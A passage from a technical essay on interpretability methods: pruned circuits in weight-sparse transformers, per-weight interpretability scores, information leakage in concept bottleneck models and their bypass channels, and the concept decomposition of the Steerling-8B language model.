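Drori imposed this condition by recording the LayerNorm scales in the full model and reusing them in the pruned model. The circuits became much larger at any given loss. Zhang found a similar effect in image classifiers with a looser rule, that each LayerNorm must divide by at least as much as it does in the full model. Without that rule, circuits from pruned classifiers looked smaller than they should have.

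The same property of normalization can restore small activations in SoLU models, where the trained network itself is suspected of relying on them. Here the network is already trained and its weights don't change. The optimizer that exploits normalization is the pruning search, and the extracted circuit evades scrutiny. Drori makes the same distinction, saying that the results expose a flaw in the pruning algorithm and have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising.

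Freezing the scales didn't fix everything. Circuits from one model became better at sentences with two people of the same gender, but circuits from a smaller model became worse. A commenter on Drori's post suggested a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which supposedly irrelevant nodes to delete to maximize the loss. A circuit that works only because the effects of particular deletions cancel out would fail this test.

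Drori's criticism doesn't apply directly to the OpenAI circuits, because Drori set deleted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. However, after pruning, Gao and colleagues rescaled the circuit's final scores to fit the task, which can also compensate for a signal that has become too weak. They acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the standard of causal scrubbing, a test that replaces supposedly irrelevant nodes with their values on other inputs. The successful attacks on the nesting circuit are better evidence than its size, because they predicted mistakes that the unpruned model then made.

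### Reading one weight at a time

One can avoid the pruning search by studying what each weight does in the full model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, July 2026) does this for samples of nonzero MLP weights from four models: one of the OpenAI models, a sparse and a dense model of Drori's, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model.

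For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. To test a function $f$, they deleted the weight everywhere except where $f$ said it mattered. If $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight deleted everywhere and $L_f$ the loss with it restored only where $f$ applies, then

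$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

They also calculated the recovery from restoring the weight everywhere $f$ did *not* apply. A good description gives high recovery where $f$ applies and low recovery elsewhere. They counted the weight as interpretable if the first was at least 0.75, the second was at most 0.25, and $f$ applied to no more than half of the text. One weight in the OpenAI model scored almost perfectly with a function that checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

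The strictest measure required the description to hold up reliably across ten samples of text that the language model hadn't seen.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse models have a large advantage, which grows under stricter testing. Sparse and dense models ranked in the same order whichever of four language models wrote the functions, although the percentages varied by up to 30 points. An earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, which match the results on a single new sample.

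Even in the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that most parameters in sparse models have an explanation if one counts the zeros, but that would be true of any model with 99 per cent of its weights at zero, however confusing the rest were. The pass rate among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter, is more useful.

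The successful descriptions show that a neuron with one apparent meaning can have several parts. A neuron that fires on numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and separate weights matter for numbers with one, two and three digits. A neuron in Drori's model fires on verbs of speech such as "whispered", but some of its weights suppress it on "thought" and "believed", and others respond to punctuation. The neuron's activation combines these effects into one number, so its label describes only the combined result.

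A low score is harder to interpret because the functions use only nearby tokens, so they can't express an idea such as "refers to a person". For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, while one that also used the previous eight tokens scored 0.83 for the same weight.

A weight could also fail because it is redundant, since deleting one of two copies may have too little effect for any description to explain. When a concept is spread over several weights, each one could look unimportant for the same reason. Deleting correlated weights together would distinguish the two cases. The effect of deleting copies should have one clear description, while deleting weights that also serve other concepts should affect several unrelated kinds of text.

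## Concept bottleneck models: extra information in soft concept values

In networks with sparse activations or sparse weights, people still have to find out what each unit represents. A concept bottleneck model assigns the meanings in advance. Its first stage, $g$, predicts the values of named concepts, and its second stage, $f$, predicts the answer from those values alone. A reader should then be able to explain a prediction by naming the concepts behind it, and to correct it by changing any concept value that is wrong.

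In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this older design and tested it on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays using ten concepts that radiologists also rate, such as bone spurs. The other was to classify 11,788 bird photographs into 200 species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

### Three ways to train the two stages

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes.

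- Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels and fits $f$ to the answers using the true concepts. The two stages work together only in the finished model.
- Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way, freezes it, and then trains $f$ on the concept values that $g$ predicts.
- Joint training adjusts both stages at once to minimize

$$L_{\text{task}}\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept}}\big(g_j(x), c_j\big),$$

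where $y$ is the correct answer, $c_j$ is the true value of concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

Only joint training lets the task loss change $g$. It can therefore alter the concept values to improve the answer.

The values passed between the stages can be hard (0 or 1) or soft. A soft value is either a probability or a logit, the unbounded number that a sigmoid converts into a probability. Koh and colleagues gave $f$ the logits in the bird models with sequential and joint training.

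On the X-rays, the concept bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.435 with independent training and 0.418 with the other two schemes, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the joint model misidentified 19.9 per cent of photographs and the other two about 24 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network. All three bird models got only about 3 per cent of the individual concepts wrong. These models pass the compliance test because $f$ receives only concept values and those values are accurate.

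### One bit below the threshold

Leakage is information in a concept's predicted value that goes beyond the concept itself. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure it as the information that soft values give about the answer once the hard values are known:

$$I(y; c_{\text{soft}} \mid c_{\text{hard}}) = H(y \mid c_{\text{hard}}) - H(y \mid c_{\text{soft}}, c_{\text{hard}}).$$

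Here the entropy $H$ is in bits.

Suppose a model must tell apart two equally common species, neither of which has a red crest. For the concept "red crest", the first stage gives every photograph of species A a probability of 0.02 and every photograph of species B a probability of 0.10. Both round to 0, so the concept predictions are perfectly accurate, but the hard value leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species. The soft value leaks that bit, because any cut-off between 0.02 and 0.10 separates the two species. The explanation "no red crest" is true of both species, so it doesn't explain why the model chose species B.

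In joint training, this leak raises the average concept loss by only 0.063 nats compared with probabilities of zero for both species. It can lower the task loss by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, so it reduces the total loss whenever $\lambda$ is below about 11. The penalty is even smaller with logits. Logits of −12 and −10 are slightly further apart than those for 0.02 and 0.10, but they add only about 0.00003 nats to the concept loss, so the leak reduces the total loss unless $\lambda$ exceeds about 27,000. Later weights can amplify a difference that looks negligible to a reader, as they can with the small activations in SoLU models.

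The definition also depends on where the hard value comes from. If it is the first stage's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1, the formula counts ordinary uncertainty as leakage. Suppose the answer is whether the concept is present, and the first stage correctly gives half of the inputs a probability of 0.6 and the rest a probability of 1. All of these round to 1, and the soft values add 0.24 bits of information about the answer. But that information is about the concept itself, so it doesn't make the model harder to interpret.

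*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) uses the true concept as the hard value, which gives zero leakage in this case. But under this definition, even rounded predictions can leak information through their errors. If the first stage wrongly reports a red crest on 10 per cent of species B and never on species A, those errors carry about 0.05 bits of information about the species.

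### Leakage without joint training

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage occurs even without joint training, which rewards the first stage for helping with the task. They used images of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, and removed every four and five. They trained a first stage to predict two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", then froze it and trained a second stage to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two probabilities.

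The true value of both concepts was always "no", so accuracy should have been 50 per cent, but it was 69 per cent. Both concept probabilities correlated with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most (−0.72 and −0.67). That position alone is enough to predict odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy.

Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a concept's probability depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent". Two inputs on the same side can therefore get different values, and the difference carries information about them. This explanation fits their other experiments better than this one, where every label was "no" and so there was no boundary to learn. Here the differences presumably reflect how strongly training pushed the prediction for each image towards "no".

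In a second experiment, each point had two features and belonged to one of three groups, which served as the concepts. Predicting the answer from the true concepts gave 74.5 per cent accuracy. Using the soft predictions gave 95.9 per cent, even though the first stage identified the right group only 87 per cent of the time. A network that saw the features directly reached 99.3 per cent, so the bottleneck had removed very little of the information needed to predict the answer. When Mahinpei and colleagues put a sigmoid on the first stage's outputs, accuracy fell from 95.9 to 89.5 per cent. The amount of leakage can therefore depend on a technical choice unrelated to the meaning of the concepts.

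They also tried concepts with no meaning. For each one, they gave every pixel a random weight between 0 and 1, added up the weighted brightness, and labelled the image by whether the total fell below a random threshold. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time with 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 points |
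| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 6.3 points |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 points |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 points |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 points |

The advantage of soft values grows with the number of concepts, since each concept adds another number with information about the image. With 100 concepts, the model's accuracy is close to the 99 per cent that a similar network reaches when it works directly from the pixels.

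Hard values also do much better than chance, and Mahinpei and colleagues warn that hard values can also carry more information than a designer intends. The way the researchers built the concepts probably explains part of this result. Every weight is positive, so the total mostly measures how much ink an image contains, and ones and sevens generally contain less ink than zeros and sixes. This doesn't explain the 14-point gap, because 100 thresholds already measure the amount of ink quite finely.

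In all these experiments, the first stage received no signal from the task, so training could not have shaped its outputs to help the second stage. The first stage computes its outputs from the whole input, and the concept loss doesn't require inputs with the same label to get exactly the same value. The second stage learned to use differences that were already in those outputs.

### What joint training adds

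Joint training can put information into the concept values that they would not otherwise carry. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained a separate single-concept X-ray model for each of the ten concepts. For comparison, they predicted the arthritis grade from each concept's true value.

| Source of the single concept value | Average error | Range over the ten concepts |
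|---|---|---|
| True concept | 0.69 | 0.59–0.80 |
| Independent training | 0.68 | 0.58–0.79 |
| Sequential training | 0.64 | 0.56–0.76 |
| Joint training | 0.47 | 0.44–0.50 |

Joint models with only one concept predicted the grade far more accurately than that concept alone would allow. The best had an error of 0.44, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. Its single concept value, which should have described one clinical sign, contained most of the information the model could extract about the grade.

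Margeloiu and colleagues describe the other two schemes as similar to the true concept. But the sequential model had a lower error for nine of the ten concepts, by as much as 0.09, and repeated runs varied by less than 0.01. This could be the milder leakage Mahinpei and colleagues found, or a continuous prediction may measure the clinical sign more precisely than a radiologist's whole-number rating.

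Joint training leaks most when the list of concepts omits something the task needs. Mahinpei and colleagues generated points with three independent coordinates and trained a model to predict whether at least two were positive. Its only concepts were the signs of the first two coordinates. These signs determine the answer when they agree, but half the time they differ and the answer depends on the third coordinate. The best possible accuracy from the two signs alone is therefore 75 per cent. The joint model exceeded 90 per cent whenever $\lambda$ was 0.1 or less.

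Each of the two concept values predicted the missing sign with an AUC of about 0.75 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Supplying all three concepts reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it, since each value still predicted the other two signs with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67.

### When a correct correction makes the answer worse

Leakage can undermine one of the main attractions of these models, the ability to correct a concept. In the example with two species, suppose someone replaces the probability of 0.10 for a bird of species B with the true value, 0. The correction is right, but it erases the only sign that the bird belongs to species B. Since 0 is closer to 0.02 than to 0.10, the model will probably predict species A.

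*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports a severe case. The researchers trained two models on images of simple objects, the first with $\lambda = 0.1$ and the second with $\lambda = 0.01$. Both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. The researchers then replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones and compared each model's accuracy with that of a second stage trained on true concepts. The first model matched it, but the second fell short by 67 percentage points. Concept accuracy, the usual check on these models, could not have revealed this difference.

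Koh and colleagues found that corrections improved accuracy on both of their tasks. But for the bird task, they had used majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same concept labels, so the true concepts identify the species almost directly. A LessWrong post, *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck*, used the original labels for each photograph. Replacing predicted concepts with these labels lowered accuracy even in sequential models, and far more in joint ones. The drop in the sequential models is weak evidence of leakage, because the original labels contain mistakes that a trained predictor may have averaged out. The larger drop in the joint models is harder to explain by label mistakes.

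People usually correct only a few concepts, which can make a model's answers worse even if correcting every concept would help. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) took models with an extra channel alongside the concepts and trained them to perform well when every concept was correct. This training did not reliably prevent partial corrections from making the answers worse.

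### Measuring how much leaks

Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage by training two classifiers. One predicts the answer from the true concepts, and the other also receives the soft values. Each classifier's average log loss estimates how uncertain the answer remains given its inputs, so the difference between the two losses estimates the leakage. In the two-species example, the loss would be one bit for the first classifier and zero for the second, giving a leakage of one bit.

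They tested the measure on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage, with up to 10,000 examples, 2,500 input features and 200 concepts. The estimate generally fell when they reduced the true leakage, most steadily when the classifier was XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Random forests were the least reliable and often gave negative estimates, although true leakage can't be negative. This can happen because imperfect classifiers overestimate the remaining uncertainty, and the two classifiers may do so by different amounts. In a preliminary experiment with joint models, the estimated leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose, although the logit calculation shows that a larger $\lambda$ doesn't guarantee less leakage.

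*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* examines one concept at a time. Its concepts-task leakage score is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $\hat c_i$ is the predicted value of concept $i$ and $c_i$ the true one. Suppose the answer is "yes" if at least one of two independent concepts is present, and each is present half the time. The true first concept supplies 38 per cent of the information needed. Now let its predicted value be 0.02 when both concepts are absent, 0.10 when only the second is present and 0.95 when the first is present. Rounding still gives the first concept correctly, but the soft value determines the answer, so the score is 0.62.

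A second score measures how much more information two predicted concepts contain about each other than the true concepts do. Both scores stayed near zero for models with hard concepts. On eight data sets, the first score had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy lost when true concepts replaced predicted ones.

Scores for single concepts and pairs can miss information that exists only in combination. Suppose two soft values each carry a hidden bit, and the answer depends on whether the bits match. If the bits are independent and evenly split, neither value helps predict the answer or the other value, so the single-concept and pairwise scores are all zero. Makonnen and colleagues' measure uses all the concepts together and could detect the leak. It is unknown whether trained models encode information this way.

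A low score can also mean that the model doesn't use its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the two scores for four designs, each trained once. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 for leakage about the answer, and two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept values don't have to carry extra information.

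Ragkousis and Parbhoo locate leakage more precisely with decision trees, which sort examples by a series of yes-or-no questions. They first grow a tree on the true, hard concepts. Each branch ends in a leaf, which holds examples that the tree treats alike. If a soft value can split a leaf further, the resulting drop in entropy measures the leakage there. They use the same minimum leaf size in both steps so that the extra splits don't come from allowing smaller groups.

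In one bird model, hard concepts could not distinguish red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The soft value for "solid breast pattern" could distinguish them, because the first stage usually gave red-bellied woodpeckers a probability below 0.7. For images of sixes, eights and nines described by length, thickness and width, soft values from sequential training allowed further splits in 3 of a decision tree's 15 leaves. The leaf with the most leakage leaked 0.23 bits, which raised its accuracy from 45 to 58 per cent. With joint training, the same leaf leaked 0.97 bits and its accuracy rose to 81 per cent.

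### What it costs to close the route

The most direct remedy is to train the stages independently and pass only hard values between them, so that the second stage never receives soft values, even in training. Ragkousis and Parbhoo compared the accuracy of such models with that of models that pass soft values on three tasks. The first used measurements of digits' shapes, sorted into small, medium and large, to recognize the digits. The second used 45 of the 112 bird concepts. The third used 18 categories of organ function to predict whether intensive-care patients would survive.

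| Model | Digits | Birds | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts | 46.3% | 56.1% | 82.7% |
| Soft, sequential training | 52.3% | 65.2% | 83.3% |
| Soft, joint training ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 98.2% | 72.3% | 83.7% |
| Ordinary network | 100.0% | 84.4% | 92.7% |

On the birds, accuracy with hard concepts was 9 points lower than with sequential training and 16 points lower than with joint training. On the digits, the joint model recognized nearly every digit from concept values that supposedly described only its shape. Its concept accuracy was 83 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the separately trained first stage, so joint training had also distorted some of the concepts. Joint training barely changed concept accuracy on the birds.

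This is the fairer form of the blocking test, because the hard models were trained with the leakage route blocked from the start. It still overstates how much the soft models depended on leakage, because rounding a probability also discards real uncertainty about the concept, which a second stage can use without receiving any information beyond the concept.

The loss in performance depends heavily on how complete the concepts are. With all 112 bird concepts, Koh and colleagues found that independent training did no worse than sequential training. The comparison with Ragkousis and Parbhoo is rough, because Koh and colleagues' models differed in other ways, including the use of soft values after independent training. But when Ragkousis and Parbhoo added the missing groups of concepts back, the total leakage in their trees also fell.

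Training the second stage on true concepts and then giving it soft predictions avoids rounding. However, *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out that the second stage then receives a kind of noisy input that was absent from its training. In the bird experiment by Ragkousis and Parbhoo, this version reached 53.7 per cent, below the hard model's 56.1 per cent.

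Ragkousis and Parbhoo also propose a compromise that uses soft values only to refine leaves that still contain more than one class after splitting on hard concepts. Readers can then see which decisions depend on leaked information. But on the bird dataset, this raised the accuracy of a hard decision tree only from 46.5 to 47.4 per cent, while a tree allowed to use soft values everywhere reached 55.6 per cent.

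Other remedies keep soft values but restrict the information they can carry. One of these, concept whitening, removes correlations between the model's internal concept dimensions. Mahinpei and colleagues trained such a model on digits and could still predict each of three concepts from any dimension. Uncorrelated dimensions can still be dependent, and the model gave each concept a high-dimensional representation that could hold information missing from the concept's single summary value.

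*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalizes the information that concept values carry about the input while preserving what they carry about the answer. The researchers report less leakage and higher accuracy in six kinds of model on three data sets. Such an objective can discard irrelevant detail, but it is less likely to remove leaked information that helps predict the answer, because it also rewards keeping that information. Two of the leakage measures they used, the Oracle and Niche Impurity Scores, are also questionable. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* found that both give clearly nonzero values for models with hard concepts, which should have no leakage.

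None of these remedies adds missing concepts to the list. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) therefore argues for keeping some leakage when the list is incomplete. Other designers give the missing information a separate channel.

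## Concept models with a bypass: task information outside the named concepts

Concept lists are usually incomplete because labelling thousands of examples is expensive and designers can't always foresee which concepts will matter. To test how a short list affects accuracy, Espinosa Zarlenga kept 22 of the 112 concepts in the bird data. An independently trained concept bottleneck model, which leaks little, then identified 47.6 per cent of the birds. A model with the same 22 concepts and an unconstrained path around them identified 73.3 per cent.

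Designers may also want a bypass because the final predictor is too simple for the task. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives the example of a task whose answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear predictor adds up a weighted score for each concept, and no choice of weights gets all four combinations right. With a bypass, the network can compute "first but not second" and "second but not first" separately, and the linear predictor then adds them. Its weights are still easy to read, but most of the reasoning happens in the bypass.

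### Three ways to build the bypass

The simplest bypass adds a second predictor. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes hybrid post-hoc models in which one predictor computes a score from the concepts, another computes a score from the network's original internal representation, and the model adds the two scores.

With a side channel, the final predictor instead receives unnamed variables as well as the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga's 73.3 per cent came from a model of this type, with 22 concepts and 500 unnamed activations.

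Concept embedding models have no separate channel, but they represent each concept by a whole vector. The network computes two vectors for concept $i$ from the input, $z_i^{+}$ for "present" and $z_i^{-}$ for "absent", and mixes them according to the predicted probability $c_i$:

$$z_i = c_i\,z_i^{+} + (1 - c_i)\,z_i^{-}.$$

With 22 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, the final predictor receives 352 numbers. Correcting a concept replaces one of its two vectors with the other, but both depend on the image, so other information about the image can survive the correction. Gao and colleagues write in their survey that these models still let a reader attribute a prediction to concepts, because the final predictor combines the vectors linearly. That attribution is only as good as the concept names, and a vector computed from the whole image may contain much more than its name suggests.

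### Why the loss does not divide the work

Suppose a model's output is a sum of two parts,

$$\text{output} = a(c) + b(x),$$

where $a$ sees only the concepts and $b$ sees the whole input. The output is a score for how likely a bird is to be a cardinal. In one version of the model, the concept part adds 3 if the bird has a red crest, and the free part always subtracts 1. In another version, the concept part is always 0, and the free part detects the crest itself, returning 2 if it finds one and −1 if it doesn't.

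Both versions give every bird the same score, so the task loss is the same for both. The concept loss can't distinguish them either, because it only measures how accurately the model predicts "red crest". In the second version, that prediction is accurate but has no effect on the answer. If someone changes "red crest" from present to absent, the first version's score falls by 3 and the second's stays the same.

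The same is true of any function $d$ of the concepts. Since the model computes its concepts from the input as $c = g(x)$,

$$a(c) + b(x) = \big[a(c) - d(c)\big] + \big[b(x) + d(g(x))\big],$$

so a sufficiently flexible free part can take over any amount of the concept part's work. Which division training reaches depends on things like the starting weights and how quickly each part learns. A designer can influence the division by training the concept part first and freezing it, or by penalizing the free part.

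The designer adds the bypass deliberately, unlike the unintended route that the soft-value models learned during training. Its intended uses include recognizing a beak shape missing from the list of concepts. A model evades the constraint when it uses the bypass for something the concepts already supply, as the second cardinal model does.

### Switching the bypass off

Debot and Marra measure reliance on the bypass by replacing its output with something that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. Their score is the share of inputs on which the model's prediction stays the same.

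They tested five designs on two data sets. CelebA has 200,000 photographs of celebrities, labelled with attributes such as blond hair that don't fully determine the answer. In MNIST-Addition, the task is to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts are enough to determine the answer. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores on both. On MNIST-Addition, even models whose final predictors were flexible enough to do the addition from the concepts alone scored low. Much like the second cardinal model, these models relied on a bypass that the task didn't require.

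Debot and Marra then added a penalty for any difference between predictions with and without the bypass. Models with flexible predictors could now add digits accurately while hardly using the bypass. On CelebA, the most accurate linear models trained with and without the penalty reached 84.75 and 84.94 per cent accuracy respectively. The penalty therefore shifted much of the weight from unnamed variables to concepts such as grey hair with almost no loss of accuracy. On MNIST-Addition, however, most of the models with simple, readable predictors either depended on the bypass to add accurately or did not depend on it and were inaccurate.

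The score needs a baseline because a model that ignores its concepts can still score highly. If such a model answers "yes" on 80 per cent of inputs, it might answer "yes" every time when the bypass is fixed at its average, which would give it a score of 80 per cent. The score is also less precise than Debot and Marra suggest. For 1,000 test inputs at 95 per cent confidence, the inequality they cite gives a margin of about 4.3 percentage points, not the 2 they state.

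A model can also make little use of its bypass. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) examined how much each bypass output varied across pictures of clothing. Some outputs hardly varied for classes that the concepts could identify, such as trousers, but varied a lot for shirts and T-shirts, which the concepts could not tell apart. On CelebA, the only bypass output had a variance of zero. Debot and Marra tried that paper's dropout method, which randomly disables the bypass during training, and found that it reduced reliance on the bypass only as far as accuracy did not suffer.

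### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that designers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Like soft values, a bypass can carry both task leakage (extra information about the answer) and inter-concept leakage (extra information about other concepts).

If the concepts are incomplete, a model can use the missing information only through task leakage, so forbidding leakage limits accuracy. Generating concepts automatically doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

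Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let $R$ be the part of the representation that remains when someone corrects the concepts, $C$ the true concepts, $X$ the input and $Y$ the answer. Sufficiency requires

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C),$$

which means that $R$ holds everything the input reveals about the answer beyond the concepts. Localization requires each concept's own contribution to the answer to stay in the component that a correction changes. The second cardinal model fails this condition, because its free part already contains the crest.

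To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term, $L_{\text{int}}$, which is the task loss after replacing all predicted concepts with their true values. Under certain assumptions, minimizing this term provably achieves sufficiency. The argument for localization is only a hypothesis that gradient descent tends to find simple solutions and that reading a concept from where the correction puts it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

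In the cardinal example, this should work if the free part sometimes misreads the crest in a photograph, because the true label is then more reliable and $L_{\text{int}}$ is lower for the model that reads the concept. If every photograph shows the crest clearly, the two versions still have equal losses, and only the preference for simplicity can separate them.

The experiments on birds support the hypothesis. Without the extra term, some leaky models stopped improving when people corrected their concepts, including the model with 500 unnamed activations. With the term added, that model responded well to corrections, and after several of them it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected. It also predicted concepts almost as well as the independent model (average AUC of 0.937 against 0.939).

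Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights for each species in each model's linear predictor. The leaky and independent models shared 4.31 of the five on average, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent models with different random starts. Without the extra term, the leaky model shared only 2.01 with the independent model.

The improvement in response to corrections also appeared on four other data sets, including an animal data set with only 9 of its 85 attributes available. On a data set of scenes with about 20 images per class, Espinosa Zarlenga also tried 75 per cent dropout on the bypass to keep it from memorizing the training images.

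### What a critic can answer

These results show that corrections can be useful despite leakage. But Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still put a lot of information about the answer in its bypass. In the sum, a correction shows that $a$ affects the output, but not that $b$ is small.

The comparison of weights has a similar weakness. Five activations with a weight of 1 each and 500 activations of the same size with a weight of 0.1 each typically contribute equally to the output if their signs are random, since $\sqrt{5} = 0.1\sqrt{500}$. The five largest weights could therefore all belong to named concepts while the bypass contributed just as much to the output. Espinosa Zarlenga found similar overlaps with other numbers of top weights, but a ranking can't measure the combined effect of many small weights.

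The bypass matters for accuracy. The leaky model is 25.7 points more accurate than the independent model, so on at least a quarter of all images, the leaky model must be right and the independent model wrong. A list of the 22 concepts is unlikely to explain many of the leaky model's answers on those images.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are useful, and that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if concepts are missing. I think this reply confuses explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining the model's prediction. A model with missing concepts but no leakage can't explain the species, but its concept values and weights fully account for its prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. Someone checking whether a model relied on a photograph's background needs an explanation of the prediction.

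This also matters for safety, because a bypass can carry such misleading cues. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the concern but sets it aside as a problem of neural networks in general. One reason to use a bottleneck, however, is to exclude these cues, or at least make them visible.

The incompleteness of a concept set also can't justify a bypass that the model uses even when the concepts are sufficient for the task, as on MNIST-Addition. Espinosa Zarlenga complains that critics of leakage seldom say what evidence would prove them wrong. With Debot and Marra's score, critics can make a measurable claim. Applying the score to models trained with $L_{\text{int}}$ would show whether models that respond well to corrections also rely little on the bypass.

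*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* addresses a different problem: when someone corrects a model's misreading of the crest, the free part still contains evidence from that misreading. The proposed model learns how the concepts and the free part depend on each other, so that correcting one updates the other. This should make corrections work better, but the free part remains unnamed. The paper also describes an alternative, incremental residual models, which search for the missing information and then try to match it to additional named concepts.

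### Language models with an unnamed remainder

A concept list is even less likely to be complete for a language model, which has to predict every word. Gao and colleagues describe CB-LLM, which runs a pathway with no named concepts beside its concept layer. Adversarial training removes information about the concepts from this pathway. This should prevent the pathway from duplicating the concepts, but it doesn't limit how much other information passes through.

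The largest test so far is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Just before the final layer, it divides the transformer's vector $h$ into three parts:

$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u.$$

Here $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of named concepts, $\hat u$ is a weighted sum of "unknown" concepts that the model learned without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The final layer is linear, so every token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three terms.

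Madsen and colleagues measure the remainder by adding up the absolute sizes of the three contributions and calculating the share from $\hat k$ and $\hat u$. That share was 85.1 per cent after the main training run and 87.6 per cent after further training, which left 12.4 per cent for the remainder. Guide Labs, the model's developer, reports a share of over 84 per cent in its announcement, *Steerling-8B*, and takes this as evidence that the model doesn't make its predictions from the remainder alone.

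However, that share includes the unknown concepts, which have no name assigned in advance, so it doesn't measure how much the named concepts contribute. The model's page on PyPI, a repository of Python software, lists 33,732 known concepts and 101,196 unknown ones, which make up three quarters of the total.

Adding absolute sizes can also mislead. Suppose the named concepts add 6 to a token's score, the unknown concepts subtract 6 and the remainder adds 1.5. Together, the named and unknown concepts have a share of $12/13.5$, or 89 per cent, but they cancel out, so the final score is the remainder's 1.5.

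A more basic problem is that substituting the definition of $\varepsilon$ into the sum gives $\bar h = h$, whatever the concepts are. Even if the model predicted every concept wrongly, $\varepsilon$ would make up the difference and the output would not change. The division therefore accounts for the output exactly, but it doesn't force information through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues discourage reliance on $\varepsilon$ by applying dropout to it during training, at a rate of 10 per cent and later 30 per cent.

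They also tried removing $\varepsilon$ in smaller models of about a billion parameters, but the drop in performance was large enough that they kept it. The PyPI page calls $\varepsilon$ a "small correction term", which is hard to reconcile with that result.

Late in the main run, a measure of the linear dependence between the named and unknown parts also rose sharply, and Madsen and colleagues concluded that both parts were carrying some of the same information. They blame this on a training schedule that hid more of the input while supplying fewer true concept labels. Further training reduced the measure from 1.91 to 1.55.

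A forum post about the model, *Steerling-8B*, objects that it could look interpretable even if the concepts it reports don't affect its decisions. Madsen and colleagues answered part of this objection with steering experiments, in which they added the directions of 72 randomly chosen concepts to the model's internal vectors. A language model then rated from 0 to 2 how strongly each concept appeared in the resulting text. The average rating rose from 0.03 without steering to 1.07 with it, and to 1.25 after training that included steering.

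The directions can clearly influence the text, but steering adds them in several transformer layers before the concept module, which changes $h$ itself. The steering result therefore doesn't show that the model's ordinary predictions depend on $\hat k$. A more direct test would set $\hat k$ to zero, keep $\hat u$ and $\varepsilon$ at their original values, and measure how much the loss rises.

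## Whether the pressure for capacity predicts evasion

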